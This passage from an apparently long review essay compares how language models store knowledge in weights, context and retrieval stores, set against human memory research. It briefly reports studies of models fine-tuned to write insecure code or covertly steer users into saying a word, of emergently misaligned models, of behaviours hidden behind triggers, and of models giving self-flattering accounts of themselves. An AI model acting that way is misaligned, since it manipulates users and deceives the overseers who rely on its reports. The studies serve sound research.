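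On the celebrity facts, the model had to pick the right name out of four. It was right almost every time with the documents in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had followed descriptions in training, and the correct names never had. It had evidently learned a general pattern that led it to wrong answers.

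The gap was smaller in other tests. In one, the model read 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and had to reverse them. Context still did better. In another, the model read pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning had some success, perhaps because word associations alone can sometimes lead to the right conclusion, but context had much more.

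The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" if it has also learned that eagles have wings. But when the documents said only which larger category a category belonged to, and the test asked for everything that followed from that fact, even having the documents in context helped very little.

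The researchers also ran a preliminary test with a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. The model saw some combinations of the procedure's rules and had to apply others. It again did better with the examples in its context than after fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few examples. The context window's flexibility therefore extends to know-how, which in people belongs to nondeclarative memory and is usually rigid.

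Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model write out what the documents implied, including reversals, and added these sentences to the training data. It then often matched or exceeded learning in context. Weights can hold information in a flexible form, but the training has to cover more of the ways the model will need to use it.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects the reversal curse to experiments on rats from the 1920s to the 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to the right place. They had learned something that was useless to them at the time, which psychologists call latent learning. Damage to the hippocampus impaired latent learning in some experiments but not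 in others.

Suppose a model trains on a text x, a question t about it and the answer f(x, t). The text also answers another question, t′, of a type the model has learned from other texts how to answer. Lampinen and colleagues predict that the model will still usually fail on t′ later if x is not in its context. In their example, x is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", and the model trains on the first question below.

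| Question | Sentence in the context | No sentence in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

To test the prediction, they trained transformers from scratch. In one experiment, a model learned 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities, along with the reversals of all but 200. Although it had seen 99% of the facts in both directions, its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero.

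Another experiment used 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 input symbols with output symbols. For some codes, certain pairs of symbols appeared in the written definition but never in an encoded message. The model could recite these definitions from memory. It could also encode messages with the missing pairs when the definition was in its context, but it almost always failed without it. People with amnesia who learn a skill can perform it without remembering how they learned it, whereas this model could state pairs that it could rarely use from memory. A model can therefore pass a test of verbal report and fail a test of flexible use on the same information.

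In these experiments, the retrieval software always placed a relevant document in the context, along with some irrelevant ones. This largely solved both problems when the training documents included examples of using one part of a document to complete another. Without such examples, retrieval raised accuracy to only about 12% on the missing reversals and 6% on the missing codes.

The researchers also built a counterpart of the rat experiments. An agent learned to navigate mazes with 20 objects each. During training, 15 of the objects served as goals and the agent only passed the other five. Retrieving earlier journeys made it significantly better at finding those five when they became goals, though it was still far from perfect. Real agents would do worse than these results suggest, because their searches sometimes miss the relevant record.

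### Reversals since 2023

By 2026 researchers had several ways to reduce the reversal curse. One is to train a model to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, so that it sometimes has to produce the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared this training in models that can read in both directions and in ordinary models that predict the next token.

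| Facts tested in reverse | Model that reads both ways | Next-token model with hidden words | Either model, if the first item is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models succeeded only if training had sometimes required them to produce the answer to the reversed question. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple statistical test could not distinguish the step between them from the step between a fact and certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. Their test would miss a more complicated connection between the two, but a model may pass a test of flexible use just by having two rigid memories.

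Separate entries also make it harder to correct a model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit to the weights can change a fact in one direction but not the other. If a developer edits "Ana lives in Lisbon" to say Porto, the model might still name Ana when asked who lives in Lisbon. The paper also cites 2026 analyses in which models that read in both directions still failed at some reversals.

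In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved models' answers to reversed questions without training them on any reversed examples. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about who is married to whom. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

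A simplified case with one couple shows how this can work. Imagine a matrix of weights with a row for each possible answer and a column for each person in the question, with Alice first and Bob second. "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the entry in Bob's row and Alice's column. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column, called x here. The added sentences strengthen the two remaining entries, which connect each person to themselves. If every strengthened entry is 1, the matrix is

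[ 1  x ]
[ 1  1 ]

Ma and colleagues show that training a one-layer transformer favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm, a rough measure of the matrix's complexity. For x between 0 and 1, the norm here is √((1 − x)² + 4). It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the simplest matrix includes the reverse fact. Without the added sentences, the two remaining entries would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + x, which is smallest when the reverse fact is absent.

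Reasoning before answering also helps. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to write out a long chain of thought. On questions that required combining two facts from training, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its context. The reasoning training also worked for a second set of facts that it had not covered. Adding written implications to the first set had no effect on the second.

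Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed names and recalled what each person was known for until it found a match. This gets around the reversal curse because each step goes from name to description, as in training. But it fails if the model doesn't list the right name or recalls the wrong description for it. The method did much worse than learning in context, though it did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts. The reversal curse is therefore not an absolute limit on weights.

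### Conclusions from scattered training data

In one set of experiments, models did better with information learned in their weights than with information given in context. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from known cities to places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". No document named the places, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people commonly ate there, without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned whether a coin was biased from examples that each showed a single flip, or learned which function connected pairs of numbers, and could state the answer in words.

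This result shows both flexible use and verbal report from weights alone. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in the context, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed three of the five. The comparison favoured the weights, since fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples and the researchers did not let the model reason step by step about the documents in its context. They had also chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning in weights, but the results were still unreliable.

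The theory of complementary learning systems can explain why this result differs from those of the reversal experiments. Each celebrity fact was a separate, arbitrary association, which the theory assigns to fast learning. The location of City 50337 was a regularity spread over thousands of examples, which slow learning is good at finding. People also build up general knowledge from many experiences, and they can state it. This result therefore gives stronger support for calling the weights semantic memory than any of the reversal experiments do.

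### Models that describe their own trained behaviour

A model may learn behaviours as well as facts, and researchers can ask it to describe those behaviours. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models fine-tuned only to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues used three of the same settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to choose risky gambles over guaranteed rewards, another to write insecure code, and others to steer users into saying "ring" or "spring" without saying the word themselves. The training contained no descriptions of these behaviours.

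The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and judged whether each answer showed awareness of the trained behaviour. With a very small adapter in one layer, the share of answers showing awareness was 100% for risk, 85% for insecure code, 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". Adapters throughout the model gave similar results, but did somewhat better in the word game.

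Two papers from 2026 reported similar findings. Some models become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* found that such models described themselves as more harmful, with no examples in their context, and as less harmful after corrective training. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia and weaker in models trained on code. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports on a model with 32 billion weights that learned the preferences of randomly generated characters. Later in training, its task performance improved only modestly, to 0.92, but its score for reporting the preferences faithfully rose sharply, to 0.83. None of the training was about self-description. A model can evidently acquire a behaviour before it can report it accurately.

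It is less clear that these answers are reports in the human sense. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect of the small adapter with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. A constant push towards risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would then be another instance of the trained behaviour, and the model would have no separate knowledge of that behaviour. In Augusto's account of the corresponding human distinction, people with unconscious knowledge lack metaknowledge, meaning that they cannot represent to themselves that they have the knowledge.

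The steering-vector explanation also predicts when reports should fail. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that self-descriptions get worse when the behaviour occurs only after a particular trigger. Developers would most want an accurate report in this case, because ordinary testing could easily miss the behaviour.

Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions after further training changed the behaviour. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such training may install a mechanism specific to the task and reveal nothing about a general ability.

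### When reports and behaviour diverge

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a clear failure of verbal report. Agarwal trained a model with eight billion weights to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from corrected recipes and another from rewards for leaving the ingredients out, but neither was given the rule.

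| Measure on 100 new dishes | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Average number of the five that it named as avoided | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it listed at least one of the five as a chef's ingredient | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The model learned the rule and became worse at stating it. This resembles a person with a habit, but the last row suggests another explanation. The training discouraged the model from naming the ingredients in every setting, even when the question was about a professional chef. A model that can hardly write "garlic" will have trouble listing it as something it avoids. Adding 20 examples to the recipe training in which the model named all five ingredients did not restore its ability to report the rule.

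Agarwal argues that the model could still access the rule in some form, because its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient. But the model in that analysis avoided garlic only 19% of the time, and a model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of dishes must avoid garlic at least that often. The 87.8% may therefore not describe the trained models.

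A broader test was also discouraging. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models and model settings from six companies how often they would do things such as give in to a user who wrongly disputed a correct answer. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

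The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour improved its predictions about that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before fine-tuning.

These results suggest that models can report strong, uniform dispositions more easily than the ordinary variation in their behaviour from one situation to another. They do not refute the experiments on risky gambles and insecure code, where fine-tuning had made one tendency unusually strong. They also show that researchers need a comparison with AI systems in general, because a model can give a plausible account of itself by describing a typical chatbot.

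### Telling trained knowledge from recent reading

People can often tell whether they have known something for years or read it this morning, though they make mistakes. Text in a model's context window has a definite position, so the model can quote it and a user can check the quotation. The weights contain no comparable record of which document the model learned a fact from.

A model's wording is poor evidence of where its knowledge came from. In the search for the free-diver, Gemini wrote "I remember reading about Cassidy Hammond." It had learned about this fictitious person from training documents, but the researchers had also taught it this style of reasoning with examples from another model, so the phrase does not show that it could identify the source.

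Experiments on planted concepts come closer to the question. Researchers add the pattern for a concept, such as a word, to a model's internal state and ask the model whether it detects anything. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Lindsey found that a model detected the Planted concept about 20% of the time and raised no false alarms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports a detection rate of 95.5% for a model trained for this task. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify the planted concept. Even a perfect result would not show that a model can distinguish what it learned in training from what it read in context, since neither normally registers as an anomaly.

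A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on some facts, put others in its context, supply a third group both ways, and ask the model for the source of each fact. Until models do well on such tests, a tester will learn more by withholding the text, as in the rules from Zhang and colleagues, than by asking the model.

### The dispute over conscious access

Testing verbal report in machines assumes that it divides human memory well, which some researchers dispute. Augusto treats the lack of conscious access as the main feature of unconscious knowledge and lists inflexibility as another, but his survey includes exceptions. In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and learn to recognise new ones without being able to state the rules. They keep some of this ability when the experimenters change the letters but not the grammar, so their knowledge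 is partly flexible even though they cannot report it.

In 2010 the neuroscientist Katharina Henke proposed classifying memory by how the brain processes information, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Her model has three types of processing. Rapid learning of flexible associations supports episodic memory and depends on the hippocampus. Slow learning of rigid associations covers skills, conditioning and semantic memory. Rapid learning of single items covers priming and the feeling that something is familiar. Part of her evidence came from experiments in which the hippocampus was active while people learned pairs of items shown too briefly to be consciously seen.

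Squire and other defenders of the standard division argue that memories dependent on the hippocampus are normally accessible to awareness. In one of their eye-movement experiments, people looked more at the altered part of a familiar scene only if they were aware of the change, and patients with hippocampal damage did not show the effect. The two sides disagree partly about measurement, because it is hard to prove that a person had no awareness at all.

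Henke's division has a practical advantage for comparisons with machines, because a tester can measure how fast a model learns and how flexibly it uses what it learned without deciding whether the model is conscious or whether its self-descriptions are real reports. The division would also remove much of the disagreement about the weights, since it puts semantic memory and skills in the same group. Slow learning of rigid associations describes fine-tuning on isolated facts well. It fits less well with the model that worked out the identity of City 50337, which learned slowly but could use the result in new ways.

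### Which store passes which test

| Store | Flexible use | Verbal report |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Usually passes, for both facts and procedures | Passes for text it contains, which the model can quote |
| Weights | Often fail on isolated facts; do better with related facts, written implications or reasoning | Mixed: pass for many facts and some strong dispositions, unreliable for trained rules |
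| Retrieval store | Passes only after the right record enters the context | Same as the context, and people can also read the record directly |

The context window comes closest to passing both tests of declarative memory, but it doesn't hold information for as long as declarative memory does. A retrieval store can keep that information for longer. The best match for declarative memory of a particular event is therefore a stored record, a search that finds it, and a model trained to use information in its context.

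Knowledge in the weights can fall on either side of Squire's boundary between declarative and nondeclarative memory, depending on what the model learned and how. A model trained on the travel-expense form may therefore fail on a redesigned form and be unable to state the rule. If the written rule were kept in the context, the model could quote it and apply it to the new layout.

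## Recall patterns that look human

The context window resembles declarative memory on the tests of flexible use and verbal report, but those tests do not show whether it behaves more like working memory, as it is usually labelled, or episodic memory. To find out, researchers have given language models the memory tasks that psychologists give people, and compared what models and people remember, in what order, and with what mistakes.

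### Primacy, recency and contiguity

In a free recall test, a volunteer hears a list of words, such as lamp, river, coat, apple, train and bridge, and then repeats as many as possible in any order. With longer lists, people usually remember the first few words (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect) better than those in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. In *The Interference Gap* (2026), people given 20 items scored 78.3% on the first, 52.1% on the tenth and 84.7% on the last.

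The order of recall has a pattern too. A volunteer who has just said "apple" tends to continue with a word that was near it on the list (the contiguity effect). "Train", which came after it, is more likely than "coat", which came before. Psychologists measure this with the conditional response probability, or CRP. The lag is the distance on the list from one recalled word to the next:

CRP(lag) = jumps of that lag made / jumps of that lag possible

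If the volunteer says "coat, apple, lamp" and stops, the jumps are +1 and −3. A jump of +1 was possible twice, from "coat" to "apple" and from "apple" to "train". The volunteer made it once, so CRP(+1) is 1/2. Researchers pool many lists to get a reliable figure.

Recency and contiguity have been linked to different kinds of memory. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) notes that recency shrinks when a delay separates the list from the test. A traditional explanation is that the last words are still in working memory if recall starts immediately. Contiguity is more closely tied to episodic memory. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry et al., 2026) cites research linking amnesia after medial temporal damage to difficulty recovering the temporal context of an experience.

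### Human scores and human mistakes

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. The tasks included repeating digits forwards and backwards, spotting repeated words, tracking who lived in which city, retelling a story, and answering questions about a map that was no longer visible. The researchers wanted models that could stand in realistically for human users, such as students, which requires the models to forget things too.

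The models forgot far too little to resemble people. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all nine models managed 20. Most scores on the other tasks were also close to perfect, with exceptions such as Llama 3 8B, which did worse than people at remembering how to craft objects from materials.

The researchers then tried to make the models more human. They told the models to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment, and in a second version also reminded them that people have limited memory. Finally, they built a system called COMPACTOR, in which the model writes notes into four slots and must answer from those notes alone. The table gives digit spans for six of the models.

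| Model | Ordinary instructions | Reminder of human limits | Four slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B (standard) | 20 | 13.3 | 8 |
| Qwen3 30B (thinking) | 20 | 4.3 | 9 |

The slots generally worked better than the reminder, but models could easily exceed the limit. The instructions allowed up to three digits in a slot, or 12 in all, so the models that recalled 19 or 20 must have put in more. The context window isn't limited to the small capacity of human working memory, and the researchers could only partly impose that limit through instructions.

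Wang and colleagues measured the fit by calculating how far they would have to shift the models' scores to reproduce the spread of human scores, as a share of the possible range, and subtracting the result from 1. On digit span, the slots raised Llama 3.3 70B from 0.32 to 0.93. But this measure doesn't account for the kinds of mistakes made. When people got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. Wrong answers from models with the reminder had the right number 87% of the time, because these models often repeated the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models with the slots often left off the end. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with the slots.

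GPT-5.4's digit-span responses became more humanlike after it saw five people's responses to the same task, but not after it saw responses to the word-recognition task, which also tests working memory. It had apparently learned what human answers to one task look like, without learning a general limit it could apply to another.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a closer resemblance to human recall in how models confuse related facts. GPT-4.1 studied made-up pairs of objects and locations, then judged whether pairs had been on the list. As the number of pairs sharing each object or location rose from 1 to 20, the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 17% to 53%. People also find facts with shared elements harder to tell apart. Yet the model still recognised at least 97% of the true pairs, and the whole list remained in its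 context, so it was failing to use information it still had.

The same model recognised every word in 12-word lists, so there was no U-shaped curve. This is weaker evidence of a difference from people than it seems, because perfect scores would hide any effect of position, and people's curves are also flatter when they recognise words than when they recall them.

### Induction heads and free recall

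Other researchers have looked for human patterns inside the model. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If a text contains "coat apple" and later "coat", the head attends from the second "coat" to "apple" and makes "apple" more likely to come next. In one version of the mechanism, a head in an earlier layer finds the first "coat" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

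Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared this with the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential account of human free recall. In CMR, each word on a list becomes associated with a mental context that changes gradually:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, cᵢ is what that word contributes, β controls how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the context's length at 1. If β is 0.7 and the words' contributions do not overlap, ρ is about 0.71. Contexts then overlap by 0.71 when they are one word apart, 0.51 when they are two apart, and 0.36 when they are three apart. Recalling "apple" brings back its context, which is a good cue for nearby words and a poorer one for distant words. The forward preference arises because "apple" contributed to the contexts of later words but not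 to those of earlier ones. If β is 1, the context holds only the latest word, and CMR recalls the list strictly in order.

CMR and the induction mechanism therefore both find where a word occurred before and use that to find what came next. Ji-An and colleagues showed this correspondence mathematically for linear attention, then fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable settings. In most of the models they tested, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR damaged in-context learning more than removing random heads. They caution that some other property of these heads could be responsible.

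CMR also explains recency without a separate short-term store. If recall begins immediately, the context from the end of the list is still active and favours the last words. A recency effect alone therefore does not prove that working memory held the words, even in people.

Two years later, Bajaj and colleagues measured what models predict, which depends on many heads together. They gave eight models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle. Averaging over 5,000 shuffles removed the influence of the words' meanings. People in free recall favour lag +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2. Five of the eight models had a clear peak at +1 and almost no preference for other neighbours. The researchers concluded that this pattern was specific to transformers and not simply human-like memory, though the models were only predicting the next word and had not been told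 to recall the list.

In a separate task, one version of Llama recited lists of 14 letters in order. After recalling a letter, it produced the next one with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. Induction heads seem to support exact copying of a sequence more than the looser association between neighbouring items typical of human free recall.

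### EM-LLM and the order of events in a novel

A more ambitious approach builds a human-like memory into the model. *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) describes EM-LLM, which divides a long text into events, starting a new one where the next token is especially surprising. It stores the events and retrieves those that resemble the current text. Its divisions correlated strongly with the event boundaries people perceive.

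*Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025) tested whether EM-LLM also remembers the order of events. It used judgements from 97 people who had read Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. The readers saw pairs of 50-word passages and decided which came earlier in the book. Llama 3.1 8B judged the same 296 pairs with the whole novel as input, once with ordinary attention and once with EM-LLM.

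With ordinary attention, the model closely matched the readers' accuracy, even for passages tens of thousands of words apart. With EM-LLM, it could judge order only when enough of the relevant text fitted in its local window of 4,096 tokens. Otherwise it did no better than guessing, even when it had retrieved the right events. Pink and colleagues suggest that the retrieved events carried no information about when they had happened, whereas ordinary attention uses every token's position. A retrieval store can fail similarly. If an agent retrieves two undated records, one saying that a user lives in Lisbon and the other that the user lives in Porto, it cannot tell which is current.

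The design based on human memory failed this test of episodic memory, and the ordinary one passed. EM-LLM might improve if its events carried time information, so the result does not rule out event-based memory in general. The result also does not show that ordinary attention is episodic, because the readers relied on memories up to a month old, while the model had the full novel in its context window.

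### One curve, several causes

The U-shaped curve can arise without any human writing in the training data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small transformers from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models trained to recall only the last few words favoured the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped curve, while a larger Llama model remained almost perfect throughout.

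The primacy effect appeared in models that process a list strictly from left to right, but not in T5, which can read the list in both directions. In the transformers with primacy, some heads directed most of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning. Disrupting the layers with these "attention sinks" removed the primacy effect but did not significantly change recall of the last few words.

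Similar patterns occur in state-space models, which mainly carry information forward in a state of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for the next item in four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models, although some favoured early material and others late material. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve in a state-space model, with a deeper dip when the input was repetitive. In *The Interference Gap*, a retrieval system called DPR also had a U-shaped curve, scoring 89.2%, 61.4% and 68.3% at the three positions where people scored 78.3%, 52.1% and 84.7%.

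Imitation is another possible cause, since most language models learn from human writing, which includes descriptions of classic memory experiments. Qwen3 30B could repeat 20 digits but averaged only 4.3 digits after a reminder that people forget, so it was evidently imitating a human limit that its own memory did not have.

*Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (Salvatore and Zhang, 2025) shows that CMR closely matches a type of neural network that engineers developed for translation. Psychologists designed CMR to fit human behaviour, while the engineers only wanted good translations, so both may have found a good solution to the same problem. This supports comparing how people and networks search for information, but it does not favour either label for the context window. In the translation network, a running state corresponds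 to working memory, and attention corresponds to the retrieval of earlier episodes. A standard transformer has no separate running state. It uses attention to reach both the previous word and one from 50,000 words earlier, so the human distinction between working memory and episodic retrieval may have no counterpart inside the context window.

### What a stronger test would vary

Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Memory in humans and deep language models* that researchers should state exactly which part of a model corresponds to which part of human memory, then test the claim on human data. They found that people remembered words from a story better when GPT-2 had given those words a low probability, although this probability explained only 17% of the variation. The model's attention weights barely predicted what people remembered.

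For the context window, a useful test would change the conditions in ways that affect working memory and episodic memory differently.

| Change | Working memory | Episodic memory | Context window so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more items | Fails after a few | Declines gradually | All nine models repeated 20 digits |
| Insert another task before the test | Usually loses the items | Keeps many of them | GPT-4.1 still recognised every word after arithmetic |
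| Remove the original material | Keeps a few items briefly | Can keep them for years | Keeps nothing, unless the software saved a copy elsewhere |

The first two rows count against calling the context window working memory, and the last counts against calling it episodic memory. But the arithmetic test was too easy to reveal a partial loss. A better version would use lists of random words long enough to cause mistakes, and vary the amount of text before the question while keeping the list in the context. Researchers could then compare the mistakes as well as the scores, and check whether recall drops most for the last items, as it does in people.

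The test would also need a condition in which the software deletes the list and leaves the model only its own notes. Any forgetting would then depend on what the model wrote down, much as a person's memory of a meeting depends partly on what they noticed. If the human pattern appeared only in this condition, the resemblance would come from the whole system of model, notes and software, not from the context window.

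## The same experience stored in weights or in retrieved text

Researchers can put one person's history, or one set of past attempts at a task, into an agent's weights and separately into a retrieval store, and compare how the agent behaves. This tests the view that the weights are procedural memory and the store is episodic or semantic memory. If that is right, training should work better for giving an agent habits, such as a writing style, and retrieval should work better for giving it facts. Xu and colleagues call the weights semantic memory, but they also assign particular events to the store, so on either view retrieval should do better with the details of one user's life.

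### A user's style and a user's facts

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared the two stores on both kinds of content. The style test used 50 short-fiction authors with at least 50 stories each. Deng gave Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, either an adapter trained on an author's stories or passages retrieved from them. Deng then hid the last 100 characters of stories not used to train the adapter and measured the probability the model assigned to the author's real ending.

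Compared with having no history, the adapter made each correct token about 60% more probable on average (a gain of 0.473 in natural log probability), while retrieval made it about 6% more probable (a gain of 0.060). Putting the author's whole history in the context window made it only 8% more probable. The adapter beat retrieval for all 50 authors.

This fits the prediction, but the measure favours training, because training on stories directly raises the probability of text like them. Three language models also compared the quality of unlabelled continuations, with less clear results: two from Anthropic judged the adapter's better, and one from Amazon judged retrieval's better. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter beat retrieval by only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Deng suggests that Llama was already better at predicting fiction, that its heavier instruction training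 makes it harder to change, or that a recipe tuned on Qwen does not suit it.

A test on real product reviews is harder to interpret. The adapter had to predict how many stars a user would give, which depends partly on the user's general disposition. It was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for always guessing five stars. Deng blames the adapter's failure to follow the answer format, because accuracy rose to 100% when the software allowed only the digits 1 to 5. But the restriction should not have changed the 79.5% of original answers that were already one of those digits. Correcting all the others would have raised accuracy to about 52% at most, so something else must have changed between the two measurements.

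To test memory for facts, Deng used 50 invented people. Deng trained each adapter on about 12 questions and answers based on one person's backstory, while retrieval searched the backstory itself. The retrieval prompt told the model to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the retrieved passages were irrelevant. Deng asked about six facts that were in each backstory and six that were not. The paper gives two different sets of figures for the facts that were present.

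| Setup | Present facts, main results | Present facts, appendix | Absent facts recognised as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with the instruction to say no | 35.3% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with a similar instruction | 70.7% | 42.0% | 53.3% |

The lower figures have more support. The 56.3% figure also appears in the introduction and in a later comparison with Llama, and according to the appendix, its numbers were copied directly from the result files. The adapter beats retrieval in both sets of figures, but by an uncertain margin. When both had an instruction to say no, the lead was 35 points in the main results and 7 in the appendix.

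Even a small lead for the adapter goes against the prediction that facts belong in the store. However, failure to find the facts may explain little of retrieval's low score. A backstory of about 3,000 characters would fill only about three passages of the length Deng used, and the software retrieved up to five. The model probably had most of the backstory in its context but answered "no" too readily.

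### Training a model to answer without its notes

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on facts in *Route to Remember*. They used simulated conversation histories for eight users, each with more than 100 sessions and roughly a million tokens, and asked questions after every session. A model with nine billion weights, Qwen3.5-9B, first condensed each session into dated notes of one sentence each. The retrieval system stored these notes and retrieved the five closest to each question. To store the same information in weights, the model turned the notes into questions and answers, and the researchers trained a separate adapter on them for each user.

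They compared two training methods on the same questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed, prewritten answer. The other method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of one model. The "teacher" is the original model with the user's recent notes in its context. The "student" has the adapter but no notes. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student answers a question in its own words, perhaps wrongly, such as "You live in Porto".
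2. The teacher, which can read the note "User moved to Lisbon", goes through the student's answer and computes at each position how probable every possible next token is.
3. A training step changes the adapter so that the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is

Σᵢ KL( P(yᵢ | θ, M, q, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ P(yᵢ | θ + a, q, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

where q is the question, M the notes, a the adapter and y the student's answer. KL measures how far the student's probabilities s are from the teacher's probabilities p, by adding up p × log(p/s) over all possible tokens. Suppose that after "You live in", the teacher gives Lisbon 0.9 and Porto 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL is then about 1.15, and it falls to zero when the student agrees with the teacher. The student therefore learns to answer as if it had the notes.

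Because the student writes the answers, it practises continuing from its own words, as it must in use. In an early test, a student trained on the teacher's answers scored 47% and tended to repeat itself, while one trained on its own answers scored 61%. The table shows the main results for questions about recent material only.

| Type of question | Retrieval | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
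|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 33.8% | 9.0% | 54.3% |
| Conflicts with what the user said | 58.6% | 53.3% | 76.0% |
| Facts that have changed | 26.6% | 3.2% | 29.8% |
| Combining several facts | 10.1% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| Generalising and applying facts | 22.5% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Facts never recorded | 89.1% | 88.8% | 81.7% |
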